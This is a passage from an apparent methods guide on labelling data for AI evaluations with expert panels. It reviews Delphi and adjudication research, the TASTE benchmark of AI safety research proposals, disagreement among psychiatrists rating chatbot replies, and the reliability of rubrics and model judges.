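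A second panel may still reach different verdicts. In a 1998 study, Paul Shekelle and colleagues had three separate panels rate the same scenarios for heart procedures, and three other panels rate a shared set of scenarios for hysterectomy. Agreement among each set of three panels on which scenarios were inappropriate had a kappa of 0.52 for the heart procedures and 0.51 for hysterectomy. Agreement reached through discussion within one panel is therefore not a substitute for a second, separate panel.

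The *IDEA protocol* is named for its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Victoria Hemming and colleagues published a practical guide to it in 2018. Experts first research the question and make private estimates. For a quantity, each gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the truth lies between the two extremes. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous estimates and leads a discussion of the evidence and of why the estimates differ. The experts then make new private estimates. The facilitator averages these, usually with equal weights, but can instead weight them by the experts' past performance.

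Averaging experts' final probabilities to produce a label preserves doubt that a majority vote would hide. If three experts end their discussion with estimates of 90%, 70% and 20% that an answer is correct, the average is 60%. A majority vote would record the answer as correct by two to one.

In *adjudication*, another expert settles disagreements between raters after seeing their reasons. Its main advantage is that the third expert judges only the disputed items. Suppose two experts are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items, independently. Out of 100 items, they would agree on 68 and be right on 64 of those. An equally accurate adjudicator who judged the other 32 independently would get 25.6 right, bringing overall accuracy to 89.6%. A three-way majority vote would be just as accurate but would take 300 judgements instead of 232. If seeing both sets of reasons raised the adjudicator's accuracy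 to 90%, overall accuracy would rise to 92.8%.

The adjudicator never sees the four items on which both experts made the same mistake. Shared training makes such mistakes more common. If the two experts relied on one handbook for half of the items, like those in the first section, they would agree on 84 items and be wrong on 12 of them, so even a perfect adjudicator could raise accuracy only to 88%. The evaluator should therefore send the adjudicator some agreed items too, as in an audit. The evaluator should also hide who gave which label, because in a small field the adjudicator may have taught one of the experts.

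### Whether rounds of discussion raise accuracy

Harold Sackman, himself a RAND researcher, attacked the method in *Delphi Assessment* (1974). He argued that Delphi studies used crude questionnaires, rarely said what made someone an expert, and seldom checked whether the results were reliable. In his view, anonymity freed people from responsibility for their answers, and the consensus was artificial because the feedback pushed people towards the middle. He recommended dropping conventional Delphi until someone had shown that it was valid.

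Two replies appeared in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor but thought it was a mistake to judge the method by its worst uses. Joseph Coates argued that people turn to Delphi when they have no adequate model of a problem, so its results should be judged by whether they are useful. Coates's defence is reasonable for a planning exercise but weak for an answer key, because a wrong label marks correct answers as mistakes even if it is useful.

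Tests on questions with known answers give more direct evidence. Rowe and Wright reviewed such tests in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of independent answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. If neither approach were better, a result this lopsided would occur less than one time in a hundred. The evidence against ordinary face-to-face groups is weaker: Delphi was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured methods.

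Fred Woudenberg had been more critical in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991). He concluded that Delphi was no more accurate than other ways of combining judgements, and that its consensus came mainly from pressure to conform. The conclusions differ partly because Delphi was compared with different methods, and it can be more accurate than a plain average without being more accurate than every alternative. Many of the experiments also used students answering general-knowledge questions, often with only summary figures as feedback, so the results are hard to apply to experts. Students who know different facts may have more to learn from one another than specialists who have read the same books, but specialists can exchange better reasons than most of those experiments allowed.

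Joaquín Navajas and colleagues (2018) tested discussion on a much larger scale in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. They asked 5,180 people at a live event questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five, then answered alone again. The average of as few as four group answers, from 20 people in total, was more accurate than the average of all the initial answers.

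The groups in this experiment did not talk to one another, so a mistake that spread through one group could not reach the others, and averaging across groups could still cancel it. A field with five experts could form only one group of that size. Splitting them into two pairs, with one expert left over, would keep some independence, but averaging two groups cancels mistakes less reliably than averaging many.

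An evaluator can also test discussion on a particular panel by comparing labels before and after it on items with trusted answers, but a small set of items gives weak evidence. If discussion corrects three labels out of 20 and spoils one, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. Yet if each change were equally likely to correct or spoil a label, at least three of the four changes would be corrections in 5 cases out of 16.

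### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Many evaluations have no trusted answers. Baig, Joren and Benton faced this problem when they built the benchmark described in *TASTE* (2026) at the AI company Anthropic. The benchmark tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Whether a proposal is worth pursuing may not become clear for years, if ever, so they scored models against the preferences of experienced researchers.

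They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a set of 45 research questions, most of them derived from real proposals, and used it to produce three short proposals for each. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field judged the resulting 135 proposals. Four researchers took each question and followed these steps:

1. Each researcher scored the three proposals alone, from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher), and marked his or her confidence on that question as weak, medium or strong.
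2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised the scores and the confidence rating. Partners did not have to agree.

The separate pairs made a useful test possible. Partners will naturally agree more after talking, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not been part of that conversation. For two proposals on the same question, agreement was as follows, with 50% expected by chance:

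| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

After discussion, agreement rose among the strong-confidence preferences but fell among the others, and it did not rise overall. Selecting only the strong-confidence preferences raises agreement from 53% to 59% before any discussion, and discussion accounts for the other nine points of the headline improvement to 68%.

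The researchers may have learned from discussion when to be confident. Before it, their strong-confidence preferences agreed with the other pair about 7 points more often than the rest did, and afterwards about 24 points more often. A researcher whose partner had raised a good objection might lower the confidence rating without changing the scores. That would help an evaluator who can discard doubtful labels, even if the average label was no better.

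The evidence for it is thin, though. The 59% comes from 70 comparisons and the 68% from 58, so chance could move the difference by about 17 points either way. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 and gained only about 2 points over their solo preferences at all confidence levels. The other six who reported strong confidence after discussion all gained more, but together they supplied only 28 comparisons.

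Baig and colleagues also averaged partners' scores from before the discussion, starting from the preferences that researchers had marked as strong at that stage. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than without averaging. They conclude that discussion added something averaging could not. They may be right, but the two figures cover different sets of judgements, because the 68% comes from preferences that researchers marked as strong after the discussion. A cleaner test would have some researchers reconsider alone for as long as the discussion took, then rate their confidence again.

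### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to summarise 129 disagreements and classify them by main cause. The share assigned to each cause is approximate because it depends on how the model interpreted the transcripts.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
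| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer its question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Misreadings, unfamiliarity with earlier work and confusing text make up about a third of the total. A short conversation can clear up many of these, though clearer proposals and instructions would have prevented some of them with less effort. Different expectations and different weights account for another 44%. Discussion can reveal these differences, but people may still disagree even when they understand each other perfectly.

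In one such case, a researcher ranked a simple proposal for detecting traces of attacks on AI models first because it seemed a sensible foundation for later work. The partner found it unoriginal and preferred another. After they explained their reasons, the first researcher gave the two proposals equal scores but still ranked the simple one slightly ahead, and the partner's order didn't change either. Requiring consensus would have forced one of them to give up a considered view, and the record would no longer show that researchers disagree about the proposal.

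### From the ratings to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals for which one researcher had reported strong confidence after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Requiring a gap this large raised agreement for proposals on the same question from 68% to 83%, but left only 18 comparisons, so the 95% interval for the 83% figure runs from about 61% to 94%.

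They got more data by pairing proposals from different questions. Often no one in the other pairs of researchers had scored both proposals, so they drew one outside score for each and checked which was higher. Agreement by this method was 64% without the two-point requirement and 79% with it.

This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. After limiting each proposal to ten appearances, Baig and colleagues had 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Outside researchers agreed with the labels on 77% of the 85 pairs where their scores weren't tied. In a shorter account of the work, Baig and colleagues also report 83% agreement when they count only the 50 of the 92 pairs for which the same outside researcher had scored both proposals.

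The 77% is an estimate of how well an experienced researcher would do on the test, not the share of labels that are right. Suppose "right" means the preference that most qualified researchers would have after careful thought. If the labels and the outside judgements were equally accurate and erred independently, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score only about 87%.

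Four people rated every proposal, but each label records only one rater's preference. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38. On 16 pairs, most of the outside scores went against the label, but it stayed in the answer key. A model could therefore gain points by predicting those three researchers' tastes. An evaluator who wanted a broader standard could drop the 16 pairs or report them separately.

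The repeated proposals also affect agreement among researchers. Four of them still appear ten times each after the limit. When every pair containing one of these four is excluded, agreement falls to about 70% on the remaining 52 pairs.

### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. They showed each model the two proposals in both orders, with and without the research questions, and averaged the results.

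| Model | Pairs matching the label |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |

The average for all 19 was 52%. If 19 people tossed coins for 92 pairs, the best would typically score about 60% and the worst about 40%, so the ranking is close to what guessing would produce. There is some further evidence in Fable 5's favour. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it scored 62% on the 52 pairs without the repeated proposals. On those pairs, the gap between it and the researchers was 8 points instead of 17.

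Models did worst on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 matched 31% of those labels when it could see the question, compared with 69% for the other 74 pairs. Researchers and models were both told to judge a proposal on its merits and not on how well it answered the question, but the models' explanations suggest that they often judged how well it answered the question instead. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

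Newer models did not reliably do better. The three best, Fable 5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5, all came out in June or July 2026, but so did Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models, which scored between 48% and 51%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest model in the test, scored 56%. Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%. Their low scores could come from a consistent preference for something the researchers disliked, but with 92 pairs, any score above about 40% is also compatible with guessing.

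The comparison with people is not fully direct, because both the labels and the outside scores came from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a partner, while the models judged alone. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, although that figure covers all their preferences, not just the clear ones included in the test.

### What agreement can't settle

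The benchmark contains easy pairs by design. About 72% of scores were 2 or 3, so a two-point gap is unusual. Funders most need help comparing proposals of similar quality, which the filter removes. Baig and colleagues also chose the filters partly by checking which ones raised agreement in the same data, which tends to inflate the result. They left out another 24 questions, judged by only four of the researchers, because agreement on them was much lower. The proposals in those questions came from a slightly different process, so the comparison isn't exact, but a procedure that works only on some batches is less dependable than 77% suggests. A test with new researchers and new proposals, with the filters fixed beforehand, would give a fairer estimate.

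The short review time is another weakness. Researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. That is enough to read a 280-word proposal and form an impression, but hardly enough to search for earlier work. Having researchers spend an hour on each of 20 proposals would show whether their preferences change after a closer review.

Even if the researchers' agreement were stable, it would not show that the projects they prefer are better. All ten came from two organisations in one small field, and a shared taste would raise agreement whether or not it leads to good research. Their preferences are the right standard for predicting the feedback a researcher would give, but if the aim is to find research that succeeds, they are a substitute for results that don't exist yet.

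*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures a different part of research judgement by its results. A model designs experiments on a fixed problem, a separate AI agent carries them out, and the score depends on how much compute the model needs to match a human expert. On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best expert attempts. This is consistent with the low scores on TASTE, because Sherburn supplied the problems, while the TASTE researchers were judging which problems were worth working on. One could carry out a few of the proposals they preferred and a few they rejected, but the results would be better evidence of which projects worked than of which ones mattered.

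## Disagreement that does not come from error

Some of the researchers who judged proposals for TASTE still disagreed after hearing each other's reasons. An evaluator who assumes that every such disagreement comes from a mistake may overrule an expert who made none. It helps to find out why experts disagree before deciding what to do about it.

### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose two doctors grade a chatbot's advice about the dose of a painkiller. One accepts the advice and the other rejects it. There are four possible reasons:

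- **A slip:** one doctor read 50 milligrams as 500.
- **An unclear instruction:** the grading rules don't say whether advice can pass if it omits a warning about alcohol.
- **Missing information:** the user gave no age, and one doctor pictured an adult while the other pictured a child.
- **A difference of standards:** one doctor thinks a chatbot should never name a dose without sending the user to a pharmacist, and the other thinks that this rule would leave people without help.

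| Source | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An expert changes the label on a second look, without hearing the other view | Correct the label |
| Unclear instruction | The experts read the rules differently, and would agree under a clearer rule | Rewrite the rule and relabel the items it affects |
| Missing information | The experts agree once someone supplies the missing fact | Add the fact, or label each case separately |
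| Difference of standards | The experts still disagree about what should count as acceptable | Record both labels, or decide openly which standard applies |

A second look should come before any debate about standards, because it takes only minutes, while the debate can take hours and is pointless if someone misread a number.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which give too little context to infer what the speaker meant, from vague tasks, which use a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". The two can look alike because both leave the expert to fill a gap.

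### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings, each psychiatrist independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as empathy and correctness.

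Agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. The psychiatrists' scores also differed more for replies about suicidal thoughts than for replies about attention deficit disorder.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly a reply conveys the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%). Rater C said in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A, who gave only scores of 3, 4 and 5, was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

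If the pass mark were 3, Rater A would pass every reply and Rater C would pass at most 28, or 8%. Rater A's scores averaged 3.8 and Rater C's averaged 2.1. The midpoint, about 3, doesn't reflect either psychiatrist's view of a typical reply.

Krippendorff's alpha for this criterion was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as a sign that some raters scored high when others scored low. A constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater had distinguished between the replies. The intraclass correlation was slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists tended weakly to favour the same replies.

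Jafari and colleagues also argue that Rater C had a coherent outlook, finding the replies both less helpful and more dangerous than the other raters did. This depends on what a high harm score means. They describe 5 as the best score on every criterion in their methods, but interpret a high harm score as more harm in their results. Rater C gave the highest harm scores, averaging above 4.7. If 5 was the best score, Rater C saw the least danger and was therefore not consistently stricter than the others.

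Some of the disagreement may have come from missing information about the user. One psychiatrist pointed out that raters have to imagine who will receive a reply, and may imagine different people. The evaluator could test this by describing the user and having the psychiatrists rate the same replies again.

### Would adjudication manufacture consensus?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would help, for three reasons. The psychiatrists had already had a calibration session, and a longer one might make them conform instead of judging independently. They disagreed because their clinical outlooks differed, so settling the disagreements would force someone to abandon a defensible position. And adjudication presupposes a correct answer, but as one psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response."

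Nobody tried adjudication with this panel, so the argument is a prediction. It is also weaker than it appears for the boundaries criterion, which combines two questions. The first is whether a reply says that it comes from an AI, which anyone can check. The second is whether a reply *must* say so, which is a question of standards, but the panel needs to answer it only once, not 360 times. An adjudicator could settle the first question without asking anyone to change their view on the second.

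Some evidence comes from a field where an objective test is even less likely to settle disagreements. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects 951 critiques of positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target was to the position and how strongly it attacked that target.

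To test the ratings, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. They resolved most of the large disagreements, meaning that no two raters ended more than 0.3 apart. The three that remained were about how to interpret a text, how intuitively compelling an example was, and whether the original position had already allowed for the objection.

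The raters sometimes agreed on how strong a critique was even when they held opposite views about its conclusion. An evaluator may therefore get more agreement by asking how good an argument is than by asking which side is right.

Some initial differences between raters came from slips or something close to them. For example, raters had misjudged by eye what proportion of a critique's claims were correct, and they usually settled these differences easily. Before any discussion, the main rater, Emery Cooper, rechecked most of her own ratings, with AI models' ratings available for comparison. Her average distance from the panel's eventual consensus fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She thought rechecking had helped much more than the models' ratings had.

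These results count against the claim that discussing such questions can only produce artificial consensus, since much of the disagreement had causes that people could identify and fix. But they don't rule out conformity, because no separate group discussed the same critiques. The raters were also close collaborators, whereas Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different orientations. The method also takes a lot of time, since four people meeting for seven hours comes to more than half an hour of expert time per critique.

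Adjudication is most likely to create false consensus when it requires a single verdict. Cooper and colleagues allowed raters to disagree after discussion and kept every original rating, so readers can see what the discussion changed.

### Schools of thought or individual habits

Jafari and colleagues attribute the psychiatrists' ratings to three outlooks, which emphasise avoiding harm, keeping the user engaged, and cultural context. But only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so we can't tell whether Rater C's views are typical of culturally minded psychiatrists. The researchers conducted the interviews after the ratings and used them to explain patterns they had already found. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so the study could not measure self-consistency, which Rair and colleagues measured for procurement experts.

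To show that schools differ, a study needs at least two experts from each, and experts from the same school must agree more than experts from different ones. Suppose six experts belong to three schools, two in each. There are 15 ways to divide six people into pairs, so the real schools would fit the ratings best by chance one time in 15. With nine experts, three from each school, there are 280 ways to group them, so the same result would be much stronger evidence. The experts should declare their schools before they start rating, as Jafari and colleagues recommend for future studies.

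Three experts are still enough to show that qualified people can disagree strongly after training, and Jafari and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof of this. The result doesn't show how common such disagreement is, or that it reflects divisions between recognised schools of thought.

### Medical experts and published sources

When a disagreement is about facts, an evaluator can consult published sources as well as another expert. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) compared the two methods on chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. People with and without medical training and OpenAI's GPT-5 first marked passages as factually wrong. This produced 834 passages for review, nearly all of them disputed.

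Each passage went both to a medical expert and to a fact-checker, who had to look for published evidence. Both kinds of reviewer also saw the comments of whoever had reported an error. Counting passages with several reviewers fractionally, the results were:

| | Medical expert: error | Medical expert: no error |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker: error | 66% | 9% |
| Fact-checker: no error | 18% | 7% |

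The two routes agreed on 73% of passages, but reviewers who found errors at these rates would agree on about 67% by chance. Reviewers using the same route also disagreed. Two medical experts who reviewed the same passage agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. The expert pairs and fact-checker pairs reviewed different passages, so these figures don't show that the experts were more reliable.

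The choice of route changed how good the original markings looked. *Precision* is the share of reported errors that the reviewers confirmed, and *recall* is the share of confirmed errors that had been reported.

| Reviewers | Human precision | Human recall | GPT-5 precision | GPT-5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 87% | 21% | 90% | 71% |
| Fact-checkers | 75% | 20% | 90% | 80% |

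Whether medical experts or fact-checkers confirmed the errors, a typical human annotator missed about four-fifths of them. The medical experts confirmed more of the humans' reports, perhaps because they recognised clinical subtleties or because the annotators' comments swayed them. GPT-5 found a larger share of the errors that fact-checkers confirmed, and Cecil and Freedman suggest that its judgements may resemble a check against published sources. GPT-5 also had an advantage with both groups because its reports were used in selecting the passages for review.

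Adjudication mattered more than the choice of route. When Cecil and Freedman used only the passages that all the first annotators agreed on, GPT-5 looked useless, with a precision of 2%.

The first annotators missed some of the newly confirmed errors because their instructions differed from those of the medical experts. The annotators were told that checking references was not part of the task, while the medical experts could count a nonexistent publication as a minor inaccuracy. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their design can't separate simple mistakes from true disagreement. A useful next step would be to ask the medical experts why they marked each error in the 18% of cases that fact-checkers passed.

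### When several labels are defensible

A single expert can also find two labels reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. If the form accepts only one label, the expert has to choose, and the record doesn't show that the other was also acceptable.

Making people pick one answer when they find both reasonable can lead an evaluator to select the wrong model judge. Suppose people decide whether a comment is toxic, and those who find both answers reasonable choose "no" when they must pick one. Model judge A rates the same answers as reasonable as the people do, but picks "yes" when both are. Model judge B never rates both answers as reasonable. B can still match the people's labels more often than A does, and so be selected.

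| | Only yes | Only no | Either | Says yes when forced to choose | Finds yes acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Judge A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge B | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Judge B matches the people's forced choices exactly, so it ranks first in the usual comparison. But suppose a website wants to hide any comment that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic. Judge A would hide this comment, as the people would, and judge B would leave it up.

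Guerdan and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from forced choices alone how often people found several labels acceptable, unless those people were told what to do in that case. In their toxicity task, the judge that ranked first on forced choices made decisions 30% less consistent with people's than the judge that was actually best, and that judge ranked only seventh of eight on forced choices. However, the original datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted the other label. The 30% therefore shows only how large the problem could be.

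The simplest remedy is to add an "either" option and define when to use it. Otherwise, the evaluator can ask experts to tick every acceptable label and score the model judge against the share of experts who ticked each one. If two experts tick only "yes" and a third ticks both labels, the shares are 100% for "yes" and 33% for "no". Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 items with both a forced choice and a tick-all rating were enough to correct a larger set of forced choices almost as well as complete data would.

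Letting experts tick every acceptable label suits small panels because even one expert can record doubt, though each item takes more thought. But the resulting distribution includes mistakes as well as considered views. If one of three experts ticked "no" after misreading the item, the 33% for "no" is an error. Disputed items should therefore get a second look before the evaluator records a distribution. When experts disagree because they apply different standards, the record should also include each expert's rule, since a reader can't tell from "67% acceptable" what the dissenter wanted.

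### The case for one decided standard

A developer can't tell from a distribution of labels whether a reply should pass. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for settling on one label per item. Senior experts explain how they judge real AI outputs, and a small group turns their reasoning into written standards. Other experts then apply the standards independently. When they disagree, a senior expert decides the label. If they keep disagreeing over the same rule, the team rewrites it.

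If reasonable experts disagree fundamentally, a larger panel considers the item under the same guidelines. If that panel can't agree either, a majority vote decides.

Goldfarb and colleagues tested the procedure on AI answers about the news. Two experts who had not written the standards reached an alpha of 0.83 when classifying types of source and 0.72 when judging whether an answer was politically neutral. Their alpha for the direction of any political lean was 0.65, just below the 0.67 target.

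The standards settle many disputes in advance. For example, an answer that argues one side doesn't fail the neutrality test if the user asked for that side. This rule helps experts judge neutrality consistently, but their agreement shows only that they can follow it. Goldfarb and colleagues don't claim that their definition is the best one, and acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might set different standards. They also acknowledge that single labels hide meaningful ambiguity, which they plan to record in future.

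The dataset of conceptual arguments mostly reflects one person's standard, since Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Other people could learn to apply that standard. On 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139 on average, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model in the test. This agreement makes the ratings a usable target for a model, though colleagues who share her outlook would also share some of her mistakes.

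Simplifying the standard can remove a disagreement that doesn't matter. Cooper and colleagues found that raters often couldn't tell whether a critique was strong but peripheral or weak but central, so they compare models with people on the product of the strength and centrality ratings. Someone who gives 0.9 for strength and 0.3 for centrality then agrees exactly with someone who gives 0.3 and 0.9.

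A single standard makes sense when someone has the authority to choose it, as a company does when it decides that its chatbot must identify itself as an AI. Experts can then judge whether replies comply, even if they dislike the policy. A single standard is harder to justify when the evaluation is meant to report what experts think, because a majority vote on standards shows only which view has more supporters on the panel.

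Escalation also needs people who haven't yet judged the item, and a field with five experts may have none left. Even then, the evaluator can calculate a system's score under each expert's standard. On the boundaries criterion, a reader would learn much more from "100% under one rule and at most 8% under another" than from an average.

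## Dividing the work between experts and non-experts

People who could not write a labelling standard may still be able to apply one that experts have written. An expert can therefore write the rules and leave the labelling to non-experts or to an AI model. Alternatively, non-experts can label everything first and send the expert only the items they find difficult. Both arrangements save expert time but let through some mistakes that the expert would have noticed.

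### From a rubric to a score

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to test whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research. An agent reads one of 20 papers and must write code that reproduces the paper's results, without seeing the original code. For each paper, the team worked with one of its authors to break this task into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these small requirements, which a model judge marks as met or not met. The score for each larger requirement is a weighted average of the scores for the requirements it was broken into.

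Suppose a paper has two findings and the first has twice the weight of the second. For the first, the agent must write the code (weight 1), run the experiment (weight 1) and match the published result (weight 2). If it does everything except match the result, it earns 2/4, or 50%, for that finding. If it meets every requirement for the second, its total is (2 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 3, or 67%.

Each rubric took several weeks to write and approve, but grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, and the team ran 646 attempts. Even at ten hours each, experts would have needed 6,460 hours to grade them all, while the model judge cost about $66 per attempt.

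To check the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with the human grades on 83% of requirements, compared with 48% for random guessing. With hundreds of requirements per paper, random errors mostly cancel out, but the scores can still be distorted. If a judge is right about 83% of the met requirements and 83% of the unmet ones, an attempt that meets 20% of them will score about 30% (0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17). One that meets 80% will score about 70%, so a real gap of 60 points shrinks to 40. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this statistically.

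Whether 83% is good also depends on how often experts agree when they use the same rubric. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses criteria written by doctors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that doctors disagreed 22.5% of the time about whether an answer met a criterion. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.36. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of financial reports, experienced analysts agreed with one another on 81% of rubric verdicts, while AI models agreed with the analysts on 85%. A model can agree with analysts more often than they agree with one another if it stays close to the majority view and each analyst sometimes departs from it. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal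 answers, found that studies rarely report how well the human graders agree, so readers often can't make this comparison.

### What a rubric misses

The UK AI Security Institute used a 0-to-10 rubric to grade long scientific answers. In one task from Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink's *Long-Form Tasks*, an AI system has to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread through pollen. To get a given score, an answer must also meet every requirement for the lower scores. A model judge grades each answer ten times, and the median is the final score. A score of 5 or more means the plan is feasible.

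Experts regraded a small sample of the answers that the judge had called feasible and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. Both used the same rubric, but the judge tended to be more lenient than the experts about its requirement to name the *vector*, the DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. Taking the median of ten grades removes occasional slips but not consistent leniency. The experts could fix the problem by dropping the requirement if it didn't matter, or by stating in the rubric that a generic vector was wrong.

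Rubrics can also penalise good answers. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that a valid approach gets a low score if it isn't in the rubric. Their routine expert check covers only answers the judge has called feasible. To measure how often valid answers score low, an expert would also have to read some of the low-scoring ones.

Nagl explains that graders of German law exams must not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, even if it departs from the model answer. They also must not penalise the same error twice. Suppose a student wrongly concludes that a contract is valid, then works out the consequences correctly on that basis. A grader following a rubric that expects an invalid contract could mark every later step wrong, penalising the same mistake repeatedly. Nagl found no study that had tested a model judge on alternative solutions or on errors of this kind.

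An answer can also meet every criterion and still contain a dangerous mistake. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted medical errors into AI answers and used the same rubrics to score each answer with and without the error. On HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the original won 60% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, while scores unrelated to the error would give 50%. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors, and 80% of their verdicts were that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. They were especially likely to say this about wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics caught least often.

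Farrow and colleagues then had an AI system check claims against search results in 380 pairs with tied scores. It caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct. An expert could use such a check to decide which claims to examine, but it is too unreliable to set the label.

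Before using a rubric widely, the expert can test it on several good answers that take different approaches, and on bad answers that look good. *RubricCraft* (2026) automates part of this by comparing different attempts at the same task. In one example, two spreadsheets show the right totals, but one uses live formulas and the other pasted numbers. Comparing them shows that the rubric has no criterion for this difference. Someone still has to decide whether the difference matters, and agreement among model judges isn't enough to decide that. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made model judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

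A simple safeguard is to let graders mark an answer as "possibly right, but not covered" and send it to the expert. This works only if the grader can recognise a promising answer that the rubric doesn't describe.

### Sending only the difficult items to an expert

For shorter items, several non-experts can label every item. The evaluator can then accept the labels they agree on and send the rest to the expert, which is called *routing*. The evaluator can also send the expert any item on which a non-expert reports low confidence.

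Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no items, and an expert needs six minutes for each, or 100 hours in total. Three non-experts label all of them. On 800 easy items, each non-expert is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. On 160 items, they can only guess. On the other 40, they all give the wrong answer because they share a misconception.

| Kind of item | Items | All three agree | Sent to the expert | Agreed but wrong |
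|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 686 | 114 | 0 |
| Guesswork | 160 | 40 | 120 | 20 |
| Shared misconception | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 766 | 234 | 60 |

The expert now works for about 23 hours instead of 100. If the expert makes no mistakes, 94% of the final labels are right. But the expert never sees the 60 wrong labels. Asking the non-experts how confident they are would not reveal the 40 caused by the misconception if they felt sure of those answers.

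With five non-experts instead of three, guesswork produces 5 wrong labels rather than 20. But the non-experts disagree more often, which raises the expert's time to 33 hours, and all 40 labels from the misconception are still wrong. The expert can find such errors by checking a random sample of the items on which the non-experts agree. With three non-experts, a sample of 60 would contain about five wrong labels, with less than a 1% chance of containing none. Checking it takes six hours and shows roughly how common the errors are, but most of the wrong labels would remain.

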